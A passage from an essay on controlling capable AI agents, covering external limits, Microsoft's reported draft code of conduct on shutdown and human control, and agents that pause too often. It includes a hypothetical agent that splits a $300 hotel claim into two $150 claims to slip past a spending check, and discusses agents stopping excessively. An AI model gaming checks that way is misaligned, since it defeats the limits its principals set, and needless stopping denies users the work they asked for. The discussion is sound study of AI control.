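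None of these replies defeats Yudkowsky's objection for an agent far more capable than its designers. They work best when engineers can cap the possible harm in advance, for example at the balance of an account, and worst when the agent is useful because it produces designs or plans that its readers can't check. External limits can reasonably be the main safeguard for the refund agent. But they leave most of the danger in place when an agent advises someone who controls a power grid, so the operator has to either rely on the model's goals or not use the agent for that job.

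### Asking the model to stop

Microsoft has drafted rules for its models that come closer to the non-adversarial principle. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, published on 14 September, that is intended to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

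A model that followed Microsoft's rule could help with the sequences that engineers forgot to list. Suppose an agent files travel expenses and the software rejects a $300 hotel bill because the limit is $200 a night. The agent could split the bill into two claims of $150, and the software might accept both. An engineer can block this by having the software add up the claims for each night, but only after thinking of it. A model that followed the rule would report that it couldn't file the claim.

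The rule is still a model-level safeguard, so it can't limit what happens if training fails or an attacker misleads the model about the rules. Microsoft doesn't appear to rely on it alone, since Nadella also called for containment in an essay a month later.

An agent can also stop too often. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, but says an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. This suggests the training has some effect, but not that Claude stops at the right moments. The employee with the $300 hotel bill would probably welcome a question about the limit, but would soon tire of being asked about every taxi receipt.
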